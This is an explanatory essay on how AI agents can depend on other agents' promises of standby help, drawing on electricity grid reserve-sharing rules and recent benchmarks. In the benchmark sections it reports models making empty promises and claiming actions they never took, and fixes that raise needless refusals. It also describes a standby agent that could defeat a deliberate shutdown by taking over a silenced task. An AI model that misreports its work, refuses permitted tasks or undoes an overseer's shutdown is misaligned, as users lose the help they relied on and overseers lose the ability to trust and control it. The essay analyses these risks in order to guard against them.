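# How AI agents can safely depend on commitments made by other agents

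## Commitments, reliance and shared reserves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. It runs code, sends messages, rents machines and passes work to other agents. When several agents work side by side, one often plans on help that another has promised, such as spare computing capacity or a backup agent to finish a job if the first breaks down.

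An agent that expects another to rescue it usually keeps less protection of its own, so a broken promise can leave it worse off than no promise. Electricity grid operators, who share emergency reserves, have dealt with this problem for decades through written rules. These rules cover what each operator owes, how others check it, the penalty for failing to provide it, and what to do when help does not come. Much of that experience is relevant to AI agents, but only by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect.

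### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners interact, have been working since the 1990s to define what a commitment consists of. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p), in which a debtor x owes it to a creditor y to bring about a condition p, and both belong to a group G that supplies the norms and settles disputes. Singh left out time for simplicity. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) adds a time interval for the promised act. Its commitments can also include a second statement that must come true before anything falls due.

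A commitment is one agent's obligation to another to do a stated thing, once a stated condition holds, within a stated time. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of what chatbots promise their users, breaks a commitment into six parts: debtor, creditor, action, triggering condition, time window and release. The agent that has promised support is the provider, and the agent that counts on that support is the relying agent. Two invented cases illustrate the six parts.

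| Part | Standby computing capacity | Taking over a task |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes | An agent that manages a pool of processors | An agent with access to the same databases |
| To whom | An agent that runs an online shop | An agent that is moving customer records overnight |
| Condition | The shop's own machines fail and its agent asks for help | The first agent has reported nothing for ten minutes |
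| Action | Supply 40 processors that can run the shop's software | Resume the transfer from the last completed record |
| Time | Within five minutes of the request, until Monday morning | Within a further fifteen minutes |
| Release | The shop's agent gives up its claim | The first agent finishes, or calls off the standby |

Checking that the second agent has properly taken over a half-finished transfer is harder than counting forty processors, because the second agent needs the first agent's notes and permissions, and some idea of what went wrong.

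The two older accounts disagree about who may cancel a commitment. Singh lets the debtor cancel within limits set by the group, and holds that the terms for revoking a commitment matter as much as the terms for satisfying it. Fornara and Colombetti let only the creditor cancel. Singh's version is probably more realistic, because providers do back out. But a shop that has given up its own spare machines needs notice, and a provider that may cancel at the moment of the request has promised very little. Singh's scheme allows terms between never cancelling and cancelling at will. For example, the pool could be allowed to withdraw with a day's notice, but not after the shop's machines have failed.

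Singh also allows a change of debtor, in which another member of the group takes over the obligation. The new debtor or the group can make this change without the creditor's consent. Unless the group adopts a stricter policy, the shop could have to get its forty processors from an agent it has never dealt with.

An agent cannot acquire a provider just by writing one into its plan. For Fornara and Colombetti, a request creates only a "precommitment", which binds nobody until the other side accepts. (This differs where one agent has authority over another, as a coordinating program may have over its helpers.) Once the provider accepts, the commitment is conditional. It becomes active if the condition comes true, and is then either fulfilled or violated. If the condition never comes true, the commitment lapses. A standby promise may remain conditional throughout, so the relying agent can hold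 it for months and still know nothing about how the provider performs.

Singh argues in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a commitment is a public relation between two parties and exists whatever either of them privately intends. His example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every passenger, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some not to show up and compensates anyone it leaves behind. The manager of a processor pool could likewise promise the same forty processors to three shops, and none of the shops would notice as long as they asked for the processors on different nights.

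### Relying on a promise

An agent can expect help without relying on it. Suppose the shop's agent thinks the pool will probably deliver but keeps forty idle processors of its own. If the pool fails, the shop loses nothing. The agent starts relying on the pool when it gives up those processors because of the pool's promise.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe this step as a bet, and point out that someone who does not delegate avoids the risk. They disagree with an older definition by the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who described trust as an expectation that leads a person to act when they stand to lose more if it fails than they would gain if it comes true. Castelfranchi and Falcone see no reason to limit trust to such cases, and they seem right about trust in general. With standby support, however, the possible loss does tend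 to exceed the possible gain.

Suppose a shop can either keep its own backup each night or rely on a pool's promise of help if its machines fail. Let c be the nightly cost of the backup, q the chance that the machines fail that night, L the loss if they fail and no help comes, and p the chance that the promised help arrives, given that the machines have failed. Assume that the backup would always work and that the promise is free. Keeping the backup then costs c, and relying on the pool costs q(1 − p)L on average. With c = $20, q = 1% and L = $10,000, relying on the pool is cheaper on average if 100(1 − p) is less than 20, so p must exceed 80%. A shop that relies on the pool saves $20 on almost every night, but loses $10,000 on a night when the machines and the promise both fail. Without the promise, it would have kept its own backup and avoided that loss.

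Here p is the chance of help on a bad night. A pool that responds to every test on a quiet afternoon may still be down in the same outage that stopped the shop, and an average over all nights would hide this.

Castelfranchi and Falcone would in any case want the shop to consider more than p. They mainly argue that a single probability leaves out why the help might fail, and that doubts about competence call for different precautions from doubts about willingness. This seems to be their paper's most useful point here. If the pool may not have the processors, the shop should test it. If the pool may prefer to rent them to a higher bidder, a test will reveal little, and a penalty may work better.

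A formal commitment does not remove these doubts. Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, notes that a creditor still has to trust the debtor before it can rationally act as though the debtor will perform. "Trust" here means little more than dependence. Philosophers often mean more by it, and for Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), trust is reliance on another's good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not let down, because they depended on his habits rather than on any good will towards them. Baier also observes that people go on buying from a shop after a poisoning because they count on the guards to deter another poisoning: "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Similarly, an AI agent can rely on another without settling the hard question of whether one program can bear good will towards another,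 if it has other grounds for expecting the other agent to perform.

An assurance mechanism is any arrangement that gives a relying agent such grounds or limits its loss if support fails. For example, a test of the forty processors gives grounds, insurance limits the loss, and a penalty that the pool must pay to the shop may do some of both.

### Why grids hold reserves

On an electricity grid, supply has to match demand from second to second. In North America, a steady frequency of 60 hertz shows that it does. Dennison-Leonard, who helped operators in the north-west of the continent set up their sharing programmes, explains in *How Northwest Utilities Harness Diversity for Efficient Compliance* (2018) that much equipment tolerates only tiny deviations from this frequency, and that protective relays disconnect generators and machinery before they are damaged. If the frequency falls by more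 than half a hertz, automatic systems begin to cut off customers.

A balancing authority is the operator that keeps electricity supply and demand equal within one area. Its control systems correct small drifts automatically, but if it suddenly loses a power station, it has to replace the lost supply with capacity it has kept free. Engineers call the loss a contingency and the free capacity a contingency reserve. Part of the reserve may be on generators already running below full output, and the rest on units that can start and deliver within ten minutes. After a loss, the operator has fifteen minutes to return its area control error, the measured imbalance of its area, to the required value.

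Holding reserve costs money, because an operator that does so on its own may have to run a generator inefficiently to leave room for an increase, or pay for plant that stands idle most of the time. Operators therefore aim to cover the most severe single contingency, the largest loss of supply that any one failure could cause, rather than the loss of every power station at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for this. Its *Disturbance Control Standard*, in the version that the US federal energy regulator approved in 2018, requires a balancing authority to prepare to have at least that much contingency reserve available and to refill the reserve after using it.

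The standard allows balancing authorities to form a reserve-sharing group, whose members hold emergency reserves jointly and deliver them to one another on request. The group then has to cover only the largest single loss among its members, not the sum of their largest losses.

### Three operators and one reserve

Suppose operator A could lose at most 900 megawatts (MW), and operators B and C could lose at most 600 MW each. If each operator holds its own reserve, they need 900 + 600 + 600 = 2,100 MW in total. As a group they need 900 MW, so sharing saves 1,200 MW.

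Suppose they divide the 900 MW equally. Each member must then carry 300 MW, which is its reserve obligation. If B loses 600 MW, it uses its own 300 and asks A and C for 150 each. Power that one member delivers to another on request is called assistance reserve. If A loses 900 MW, it uses all the reserve in the group, two thirds of which comes from B and C. Sharing also speeds up the response because, as Dennison-Leonard points out, several generators that each raise their output a little will replace a loss faster than one that has to raise its output a lot.

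Suppose A loses its 900 MW and B and C, for whatever reason, send nothing. A is then 600 MW short because it relied on their promises. If it had operated alone, it would have held the full 900 MW in reserve and covered the loss.

The group can also fall 600 MW short if A loses 900 MW and B loses 600 MW at the same time, because the combined loss is 1,500 MW and the reserve is only 900 MW. This shortage occurs even if every member delivers everything it owes. Penalties and inspections can make a reluctant member deliver, but they cannot produce reserve that the group never held. If all three operators suffer their largest loss together, the shortage is 1,200 MW, the same amount that sharing saved. The worst shortage equals the saving in any group that covers only its largest single loss, because both are the sum of the members' largest losses minus the largest of them. In effect, the members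 have promised the same reserve to each other several times over, much as the airline does with its seats, but they do it openly.

Whether this is prudent depends on how often losses coincide. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the three suffered its largest loss in one hour out of a thousand, independently of the others. Two or more would then do so in the same hour about three times in a million hours, or once in 38 years. In practice, operators in the area of the Northwest Power Pool, now the Western Power Pool, called on contingency reserve in only about 1% of hours in most years, according to Dennison-Leonard, and several of them suffered major losses together even more rarely. The group estimated its members' combined saving at roughly 5,000 MW, equivalent to more than a dozen large generating stations.

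A second loss causes trouble if it comes before the group has refilled its reserve, even if it doesn't happen in the same minute as the first. NERC's standard takes account of this. If several losses within the recovery and refilling periods add up to more than the most severe single contingency, the group must still send what reserve it can, but it does not breach the standard by failing to recover in full. NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance* (2015) explains that the rule was meant to cover only events for which operators plan, leaving larger ones to other standards. The 600 MW would still be missing, however, and some customers may lose power. An experienced operator once advised Dennison-Leonard to picture neighbouring grids as boats lashed tightly together, where one that sinks can take others down with it.

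### From megawatts to agents

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Three online shops that could lose 90, 60 and 60 processors can share 90 spare ones instead of keeping 210 in total. One standby agent can promise to take over from any of three others, and can keep that promise as long as only one of them is down at a time.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A megawatt from C will usually do the same work as a megawatt from B, and operators can meter it, whereas two agents that take over the same database transfer may do it very differently. Grid operators are also few, regulated and well known to one another. Dennison-Leonard lists peer pressure among the tools that keep members from shirking, and notes that operators don't want to explain to a vice president why the company's reputation suffered. An AI agent may exist for only an hour and have no reputation to protect. The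 largest difference is probably in the evidence. Regulators let a group cover only one worst loss because they have decades of data on how rarely such losses coincide. No one has such data on AI agents because they are too new.

So the grid can supply questions, and rules that operators have tested on one another. It cannot prove that the same rules will work on AI agents. The questions apply to any promise of support:

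- What exactly does the provider owe, and when?
- Can it do what it promises, or is the promise what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment, one that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry out?
- Can anyone check that the support is ready, and afterwards that it came?
- Does it pay the provider to keep its word when somebody else wants the same processors?
- Who bears the loss if it does not?
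- What is the relying agent's fallback, the thing it does when support is late, partial or absent?
- Do failures coincide, so that the help disappears just when several agents need it?

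## What a promise of support has to specify

The members of the Western Power Pool's reserve-sharing group have written almost a hundred pages of rules about what they owe one another. The current version, *Reserve Sharing Program Documentation* (2026), took effect on 1 September 2026 and covers 33 balancing areas, from Alberta to Arizona. Much of it deals with points that a simple promise to help in an emergency would leave open, such as how much help, after what sort of emergency, and for how long. Operators can't negotiate these points while the grid's frequency is falling. Only a committee of the member operators may change the group's policies, according to the pool's *Reserve Sharing Group Committee* page.

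### How much each member must hold

Each member's reserve obligation starts from one formula:

obligation = 2 × M × (member's generation + load) ÷ (group's generation + load)

M is the group's most severe single contingency, and load is the electricity that customers use. M, generation and load are all averages over the previous calendar year. If M is 1,000 MW, the group must hold 2,000 MW, and a member with a 10% share of the group's generation and load must hold 200 MW.

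The pool's computer then compares the group's total with the largest loss that could happen at that moment, and repeats the comparison at least every six seconds. If a loss of 2,200 MW became possible, every obligation would rise by a tenth, and the member with the 10% share would need 220 MW. (A further adjustment covers zones that the power lines cannot fully supply from outside.)

Until the summer of 2026, a regional standard set a different minimum, which Langbaum's *New WPP RSG Rules Provide Significant Benefits to Members, Region* gives as 3% of generation plus 3% of load. WECC (2025), the body that promotes reliability on the western grid, asked regulators to retire that standard because its levels had been negotiated and no technical study had shown that they made the grid more reliable. In the zone that covers the Pacific Northwest and Montana, operators routinely held over 3,000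 MW against a largest loss of about 1,200 MW. WECC was arguing for repeal, and a negotiated level can still be prudent. But by its account, western operators had held similar reserves since 1996 without ever producing an engineering reason for them.

The new factor of two is also a choice, since NERC's standard requires covering only one such loss. The most likely reasons for doubling the average are that the possible loss on a given day may be well above average, and that a second failure may come before the first is over.

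### Why help needs limits

Reliable help gives those who receive it less reason to prevent losses, a side effect that insurers call moral hazard. Suppose an online shop's machines fail on 2% of nights, or on 1% if its agent spends $5 a night on maintenance, and that a failure without help costs $10,000. On its own, the shop saves $100 a night on average by spending the $5. But suppose a pool of processors rescues the shop free of charge in 99 failures out of 100. A failure then costs the shop only $100 on average, so the $5 of maintenance saves it only $1 a night. The shop stops paying for maintenance, and the pool gets twice as many calls.

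An agent told to keep costs down could reach the same answer by arithmetic, without any bad faith. It would perhaps do so more reliably than a human manager, who might keep maintaining the machines out of habit.

The pool's formula also allows moral hazard, because it ignores how large a loss each member could cause. Suppose the member with the 10% share builds a power station that raises M from 1,000 to 1,200 MW. The group must then hold 400 MW more, but if the shares stay the same, the builder holds only 40 MW of that. The rules address this by requiring the committee to approve any change to the group's long-term limit on its largest loss, currently 1,600 MW.

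A member can also hold less reserve than it owes. When the reserve available in the group falls below what the members owe, the computer divides the shortage among all of them in proportion to their obligations. If the member that owes 200 MW held nothing, a member with a 20% share would have to find another 40 MW. This keeps the group covered, but the honest members have to supply extra reserve until the offender is penalized.

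### Own reserves first

Insurers limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, and the pool has a similar rule. A member must commit its own reserve, in an amount at least equal to its full obligation, before it may ask for help, and it may then ask only for the rest of the loss. A member that owes 200 MW and loses 700 MW commits its own 200 MW and may request 500 MW. If it loses 150 MW, it must cover the whole loss itself. If it loses 700 MW but reports that it has used only 150 MW of its 200 MW, the computer subtracts the missing 50 MW from the help it receives.

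This rule is a weaker deterrent than a car insurance deductible. The driver pays with money she would otherwise have kept, but the member has already paid to have 200 MW ready, and using it costs little more than the fuel and the trouble of replacing it. The rule is probably more useful for keeping small losses away from the group and for stopping a member from saving its own reserve while it uses its neighbours'. For the shop, where the deductible could be cash, a charge of $1,000 per rescue would be enough. Maintenance would then save about $11 a night, so the agent would again have reason to spend the $5 on it.

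Sometimes the failure also takes out some of the reserve. Suppose 80 of the member's 200 MW of reserve were at the power station that broke down. The rules count those 80 MW as already used, so the member can still ask for help. But it can still request at most 500 MW, the loss minus its obligation. So it seems to be left 80 MW short, which it would have to buy or find elsewhere.

### Which emergencies count

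A member may call on the group only after what the rules term a qualifying event, and there are four kinds:

- a sudden loss of generation;
- a sudden loss of imported power because transmission equipment has failed;
- the sudden return of demand that the operator had been holding down as a resource;
- an energy emergency of the highest level, which a separate organisation, the reliability coordinator, has to declare.

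An operator that underestimates demand on a hot afternoon doesn't qualify for the group's help unless the shortage becomes a declared emergency. Even then, it must use all its own reserve, including any above its obligation, and should check whether its neighbours have energy available. It may use the group's help to avoid cutting off customers, but not to rebuild its reserve.

The definition of a lost generator includes a unit that fails to start because its equipment is faulty, but not one that fails to start because nobody procured the fuel. The price of help helps explain this exclusion. A member that receives help pays the providers for the energy at the average of the day-ahead prices at two trading hubs. In one of the pool's own examples, those prices are $50 and $75 per megawatt-hour, so help costs $62.50 per megawatt-hour. At that price, 500 MW for an hour would cost $31,250. The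 members charge each other nothing for transmission, and the programme sets no fee for keeping reserve ready, which each member does in exchange for the others doing the same.

Since the price is based on the day-ahead market, no provider can exploit a neighbour in trouble. But the member receiving help could still take advantage of the arrangement. If power is scarce and sells for $500 on the day, a member that can get help at $62.50 could save money by not buying fuel and waiting for its generator to "fail". The definition of the event has to discourage this, because the price doesn't.

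Another exclusion prevents help that could do harm. The Bonneville Power Administration, a large operator in the north-west, has protective schemes that disconnect generators when certain major lines fail, to keep the rest of the network from overloading. If the other members replaced the missing power, they could undo that protection. So the group does not treat the disconnection as a contingency, and Bonneville has to notify the pool's staff when it happens.

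AI agents need an exclusion like this even more. An agent may go silent because its owner, or a program that monitors it, has shut it down on purpose. A standby agent that knew only about the silence would pick up the task and defeat the shutdown. A promise to take over should therefore exclude deliberate shutdowns, and whoever shuts down an agent should have to notify the standby.

### Dividing a request and ending it

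The pool's computer divides a request among the other members in proportion to their obligations. In the example, the other members owe 1,800 MW in total. If all of them respond to the request for 500 MW, a member with a 20% share, which owes 400 MW, delivers 500 × 400/1,800, or about 111 MW. Every responding member gives up the same fraction of its obligation, here about 28%, and keeps the rest for the next failure. Members don't have to bargain, and the requester can't take everything from one of them. In practice, the computer turns to nearby zones first, so fewer members may each deliver more.

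A member can also flag itself as unable to provide help, and it can still receive help while the flag is up. If members lost that protection by raising the flag, an operator with a faulty control system would have a reason to hide the fault, and the others would go on relying on reserve that wasn't going to arrive. A member might raise the flag just to avoid work, but it seems better to let members report problems without losing protection and to look into suspicious cases afterwards. The pool could use an existing procedure for this. According to the Western Power Pool's *WPP Reserve Sharing Group Event Report Template*, staff report any misuse of the programme to the committee, whose chair may demand a written account from the member.

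Help has a time limit as well. After an ordinary loss, a member may rely on the group for 105 minutes from the start of the event, so a member that waits an hour before asking has 45 minutes left. In a declared energy emergency, the 105 minutes start at the request, and a new declaration counts as a new event only if the member has been out of the emergency for more than an hour. Without these limits, a member could keep using the group's reserve as ordinary supply, and the reserve would not be available for the next failure.

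In August 2026 the limit rose from 60 minutes to 105, matching NERC's standard, which allows 15 minutes for recovery and another 90 to restore the reserve. According to WECC, an hour had become too short because most western operators now take part in a market that requires them to balance their supply and demand 75 minutes before each operating hour. An operator that lost a power station could not arrange replacement power for the next hour in time, and when its 60 minutes ran out it might have to declare an emergency or cut off customers. With 105 minutes, it has at least half an hour to find a replacement.

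A time limit on support has to be long enough to arrange a replacement, and how long that takes can change with the market. If the online shop needs three hours to rent and set up new machines, a pool that lends it processors for one hour only delays the outage.

### When the provider has an emergency of its own

A provider may take its reserve back if it suffers a qualifying event itself. Suppose the member delivering 111 MW loses a 300 MW power station. It has 289 MW of its obligation left to cover the loss, so it needs 11 of the 111 MW back, and the computer spreads those 11 MW over the remaining members.

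A bigger second loss shows why the size of the shared reserve matters. If the same member loses 600 MW, it takes back all 111 MW, commits its full 400 MW, and requests 200 MW from the group. The remaining members, who owe 1,400 MW between them, must then supply 500 MW to the first requester and 200 MW to the second, which uses half of what they hold. If the group had covered its average largest loss only once, it would have had 1,000 MW against losses of 1,300 MW, leaving it 300 MW short.

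As in Singh's scheme, the group limits when a provider may cancel. A provider may withdraw only for an emergency of its own, and may take back only what it needs to recover. It may not withdraw to get a better price elsewhere, and a member may not count reserve that it has sold to somebody else. When a provider withdraws, its duty passes automatically to the other members, so the requester doesn't have to look for a new provider.

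The group probably could not work without this right to withdraw. Few operators would join if they might have to cut power to their own customers to supply a neighbour, and one that did join would probably break the promise when the time came. An agent that relies on support is better off with a provider that has stated when it will withdraw, because the agent can then plan for that case.

### The same terms for an AI agent

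Most of these terms also apply to standby processors, with the processor-hour replacing the megawatt-hour. A promise to take over a task is harder to specify. Suppose five companies each have an agent that moves customer records overnight, and the agents agree to stand by for one another. Their terms might look like this.

| Term | Reserve-sharing group | Five transfer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to hold | A share of twice last year's average largest loss | Two agents on standby each night, by rota |
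| Events that count | Sudden loss of generation or imports, return of demand, declared emergency | A crash, or no report for ten minutes |
| Exclusions | Lack of fuel, certain deliberate disconnections | Expired access key, exhausted budget, deliberate stop |
| Own effort first | Reserve equal to the full obligation | One restart from the last completed record |
| Division of a request | In proportion to obligations | The first agent on the rota takes the whole job, and the second waits for another failure |
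| Time limit | 105 minutes from the event | Four hours from the failure |
| Payment | Average of two day-ahead prices | The standby's running costs at rates agreed in advance, up to a cap |
| Withdrawal | The provider's own qualifying event | Failure of the standby's own transfer, after it reaches a completed record and hands over its notes |
| Unable to provide | Can still receive help | Can still receive help |

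Several rows are easy to write. The agents can measure ten minutes of silence. An expired access key is much like unbought fuel, since in both cases the owner neglected something within its control. The agents could also borrow the pool's rule on bought-in power, which says that if a member relies on a seller outside the group and the seller fails to deliver, the failure counts as the member's own. Likewise, a standby agent that passes the job to another agent should answer for the result.

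The row on the amount to hold is already hard to apply. If the largest single loss is one transfer, the group should cover two, so each of five equal members owes 2 × 1 × 1/5, or 0.4 of a takeover. An agent can't keep 0.4 of a takeover ready, but it can be on duty two nights in five. Such a rota still counts all takeovers as equal, even though one company may have ten thousand tidy records to move and another four million with errors. On the grid, everyone agrees in advance that a loss of 700 MW is seven times a loss of 100 MW.

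The agents could choose their own unit, but none of the obvious ones is good. A count of records treats them all as equal, though one may take a moment and the next may require deciding which of two conflicting addresses is right. Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and by which its supplier usually charges, measure effort, but a weak agent can use millions of them and make no progress. The hours that a skilled person would need come closer to measuring difficulty, but somebody has to estimate them, which is especially hard for the remainder of a job that has just gone wrong. A correct transfer and a corrupted one can also score the same on any of these measures.

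The practical answer is probably to cap the promise. The standby promises up to four hours of work and $200 of running costs, not a finished transfer. It can state this exactly, and others can check it. But the relying agent wants the finished transfer, so it should give up less of its own protection for promised effort than an operator does for promised megawatts.

The rule that a party must try its own remedies first also works differently for agents. An operator that has lost a power station can still commit its reserve and request help, but a crashed agent can do neither, so another program must restart it and call the standby if that fails. An operator also does no harm by using its own reserve first, whereas a confused agent that must keep trying before it may ask for help can damage the records the standby will need. This is why the table allows only one restart. A money charge might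 be a better deductible, because it falls on the owner and doesn't delay the rescue.

Thirty operators can jointly supply 500 MW because their contributions add up. But if four agents work on one half-finished transfer, two of them may write to the same record unless somebody first divides the records among them. It is simpler to give the whole job to one agent and use a rota to even out the burden over time, which works as long as the jobs are of similar size.

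Withdrawal is the most awkward term to specify. When a provider takes back 11 MW, other members replace it with identical electricity, but an agent that takes over a transfer a standby has dropped halfway gets two sets of notes and perhaps two explanations of what went wrong. The records may also be in a worse state than if nobody had stepped in. So a standby should reach a safe stopping point before it leaves. But it is leaving because its own transfer has failed, and every minute it takes to exit delays its own recovery. The five companies would have to agree beforehand how many minutes that exit may take.

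## Whether a promise can be kept when it is made

Careful terms are useless if the standby agent can't carry them out. Suppose one of the five transfer agents tells another, "I'll take over if you go silent", but the agent making the promise runs only when it receives a message. A crashed agent sends no messages, so the standby will never start. A standby that could take over might make the same promise, so the other agent can't tell from the wording alone whether the promise can be kept.

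A promise of support can fail in at least four ways, and some of them show up earlier than others.

| Failure | In the transfer example | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing can start the standby while the other agent is silent | The standby's configuration, when it promises |
| Never set up | The standby has a scheduler that could check on the other agent, but never creates the check | The standby's tool calls, when it promises |
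| Forgotten | The standby is running and sees the silence, but carries on with something else | A trial, or the real failure |
| Broken | The standby notices the silence and decides to work for someone else | Usually the real failure |

A penalty may deter a provider from breaking a promise it can keep. It does little to prevent promises that the provider is unable to keep when it makes them, except by giving the provider's owner a reason to check what the agent can do.

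### Promises that nothing could carry out

Tang and colleagues sort empty commitments by what is missing. In a capability failure, the agent lacks the tool it needs, as when it promises to email a summary but cannot send email. In a temporal failure, the agent will not be running when it is due to act, and nothing can start it. In an agentive failure, the agent promises that somebody else will act ("a colleague will call you back") but has no way to give anyone the job.

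If the agent has a suitable tool, its promise is feasible. Tang and colleagues call the promise anchored only if the agent also calls the tool before it ends its turn. For example, "I'll remind you at nine" is anchored if the agent creates the reminder in the same turn. The test checks only whether the agent called the right tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

The test used 293 requests that invite a promise, such as requests to send a reminder, watch for an event, arrange a callback, deliver something later or remember a fact for next time. Models answered them in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones, such as a clock and a document search. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a ticket system that passes work to people. Each setup was run with and without a statement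 in the prompt of what the model could do after its reply.

With no tools and no such information, four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they had not in 8.7%. Their failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4%. It usually declined openly or told the user how to get the result without its help.

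GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the responses, including its own. To check its grading, two people labelled 300 responses, 100 of them twice. They agreed closely with each other, and the model matched 77% of their 400 labels. Its typical mistake was to call a reply an empty promise when the people read it as a refusal or a question. Counting all such disagreements as successes lowers the 45.9% figure to 31.5%, which is still high.

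The results also depend on which requests were tested. About half came from templates the researchers wrote, and these failed about twice as often as requests taken from voice-assistant commands. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, Tang and colleagues found only about 0.4 empty promises per thousand replies after correcting for false alarms, because few users asked for anything to happen later. But a standby agent gets such requests all the time, so the benchmark is probably the better guide to its behaviour.

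Each added tool removed only the failures it addressed. With a scheduler, the open-weight models' failure rate was 14.8% and temporal failures almost vanished, but the models kept promising emails they could not send. Some also failed to use the scheduler. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the open-weight models failed to make a tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

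The models' role also mattered. Without tools, the open-weight models failed less often when they acted as customer-support agents for a utility company, in 30.6% of responses. But 27.3% of the promises they made in that role were agentive failures, compared with 1.3% when they acted as general assistants. An agent that coordinates others might similarly tend to promise work on their behalf.

All these promises were made to users, so applying the results to promises between agents is an inference. It seems reasonable, because a model that is wrong about its own runtime will be wrong whether it is talking to a user or another agent. The rates could still be quite different, because agents may exchange structured messages instead of chatty replies, and a relying agent can ask for the ID of the scheduled check and look it up, which few human users would do.

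### What the fixes cost

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open-weight models. The simplest adds a few sentences to the prompt stating whether the agent can run later, schedule tasks, remember things or pass work to people. A "capability card" also tells the model to call the right tool now or admit that it can't help. The third fix runs a checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

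| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A refusal is needless when the agent could have done what it declined to do. Needless refusals can't occur in the setup without tools, because the agent can do nothing that was asked there. Rewriting looks best in the table, but it raised needless refusals by 5 points in the setup with memory. It also only turns a promise the agent would not have kept into an honest refusal, without adding the missing tool call.

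A needless refusal costs a relying agent much less than an empty promise. In the earlier example, the online shop could pay $20 a night for its own backup or risk a 1% chance of losing $10,000. If the pool refuses needlessly, the shop spends an unnecessary $20. If the shop relies on an empty promise, it loses $100 a night on average, which is $80 more than the backup would have cost. Per hundred requests, the capability card would prevent 4.4 failures, saving $352, and add at most 8.8 refusals, costing $176. At these invented prices, even the fix that causes the most refusals would save more than it costs.

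None of the three fixes reliably made a model use the scheduler it had. The relying agent may be able to address this itself by treating a promise as binding only after seeing proof that the scheduled check exists.

### Promises that agents forget

A scheduler can start the standby at the right time, but the standby still has to recognise that its promise is now due. Psychologists call this prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, as opposed to remembering a fact.

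*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models over a simulated week of 80 steps. The models had to keep up an ordinary routine while carrying out 81 deferred tasks, each at the right moment. The score penalizes both missed tasks and actions taken at the wrong time. The best of eight agent setups averaged 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with it. No setup averaged more than 50% on tasks carried over from an earlier day, or on tasks whose instructions had changed. A standby promise may well involve both conditions, since the agent can hold it for weeks while the parties revise the terms.

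The agents did worst when they had to look for the signal, for example in an email inbox. Excluding the clock, no setup caught more than 17% of such signals. Automatic reminders every half hour helped a little, but wrong actions rose from 199 to 489 across the eight models. A standby agent could, for example, wrongly take over a transfer that never stopped, so that two agents write to the same records.

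Asking a provider now and then whether it remembers an agreement may not help much, because a model that recalls a fact when asked may still fail to act on it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would bring up a fact that the user had mentioned early in a conversation, such as a cello in the boot of a taxi, when it mattered later. Leading models recalled such facts about 98% of the time when asked directly, even in very long conversations, but they became much worse at acting on them unprompted. GPT-4.1 gave the needed warning in 73% of plain cases, but in only 37% when the user's message also contained another request. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning effort, managed 98% and 92%, but it also gave a warning in 56% of the cases where none was needed.

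These facts were mentioned in passing, so they were probably easier to overlook than an explicit promise. Newer models also outperform the ones in both studies, so the exact rates are likely out of date. The difference between recalling a promise and acting on it is still worth testing for, and asking a provider "do you remember?" tests only recall.

One remedy is to keep pending promises in a separate store. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each entry holds a goal, any conditions on it, and links to the messages it came from. When something new happens, the model decides whether to act, look for a missing fact or wait. The system deletes a one-off entry once the agent has acted, or once the goal has been met or withdrawn. On PM-Bench, the system cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed from 56.8% to 24.7%,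 and also reduced false alarms. But a provider that misses a quarter of its tasks would still be too unreliable for the shop, which needed help to arrive more than 80% of the time.

If the condition is as simple as ten minutes of silence, it is better to have an ordinary program watch the clock and start the standby with its instructions than to depend on a model's memory. The model's judgement is needed only for vaguer conditions, such as a transfer that is running but seems to be going wrong.

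### What counts as reserve on the grid

The Western Power Pool counts only the contingency reserve that a generator can deliver within ten minutes. If a generator has 300 MW to spare but can raise its output by only 12 MW a minute, the pool counts 120 MW. It doesn't count reserve that has already been sold. Members must also check whether power lines could prevent them from delivering what they report, and they must keep the reported figure up to date. Updating matters for agents too, because a promise that was feasible on Monday may be impossible by Wednesday if an access key expires or the budget runs out.

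Two members must not both count the same capacity. If they jointly own a power station with 100 MW to spare and each reports the full 100 MW, the group will appear to have 200 MW when it has only 100. The group may still offer the same megawatt to many members, as long as its total includes only capacity that exists.

Even reserve that exists may be in the wrong place. The pool divides its territory into ten zones, and the power lines between them can limit deliveries at times. Its computer compares the largest possible loss in each zone with the reserve that members there must hold plus what the lines could bring in. Suppose a zone could lose 800 MW, its members must hold 500 MW, and the lines have room for another 200 MW. The zone is 100 MW short, and its members must make up the difference themselves, however much reserve there is elsewhere. Distance also affects the order in which requests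 are sent. A request from eastern Colorado goes first to western Colorado and reaches Alberta only at the sixth and last step.

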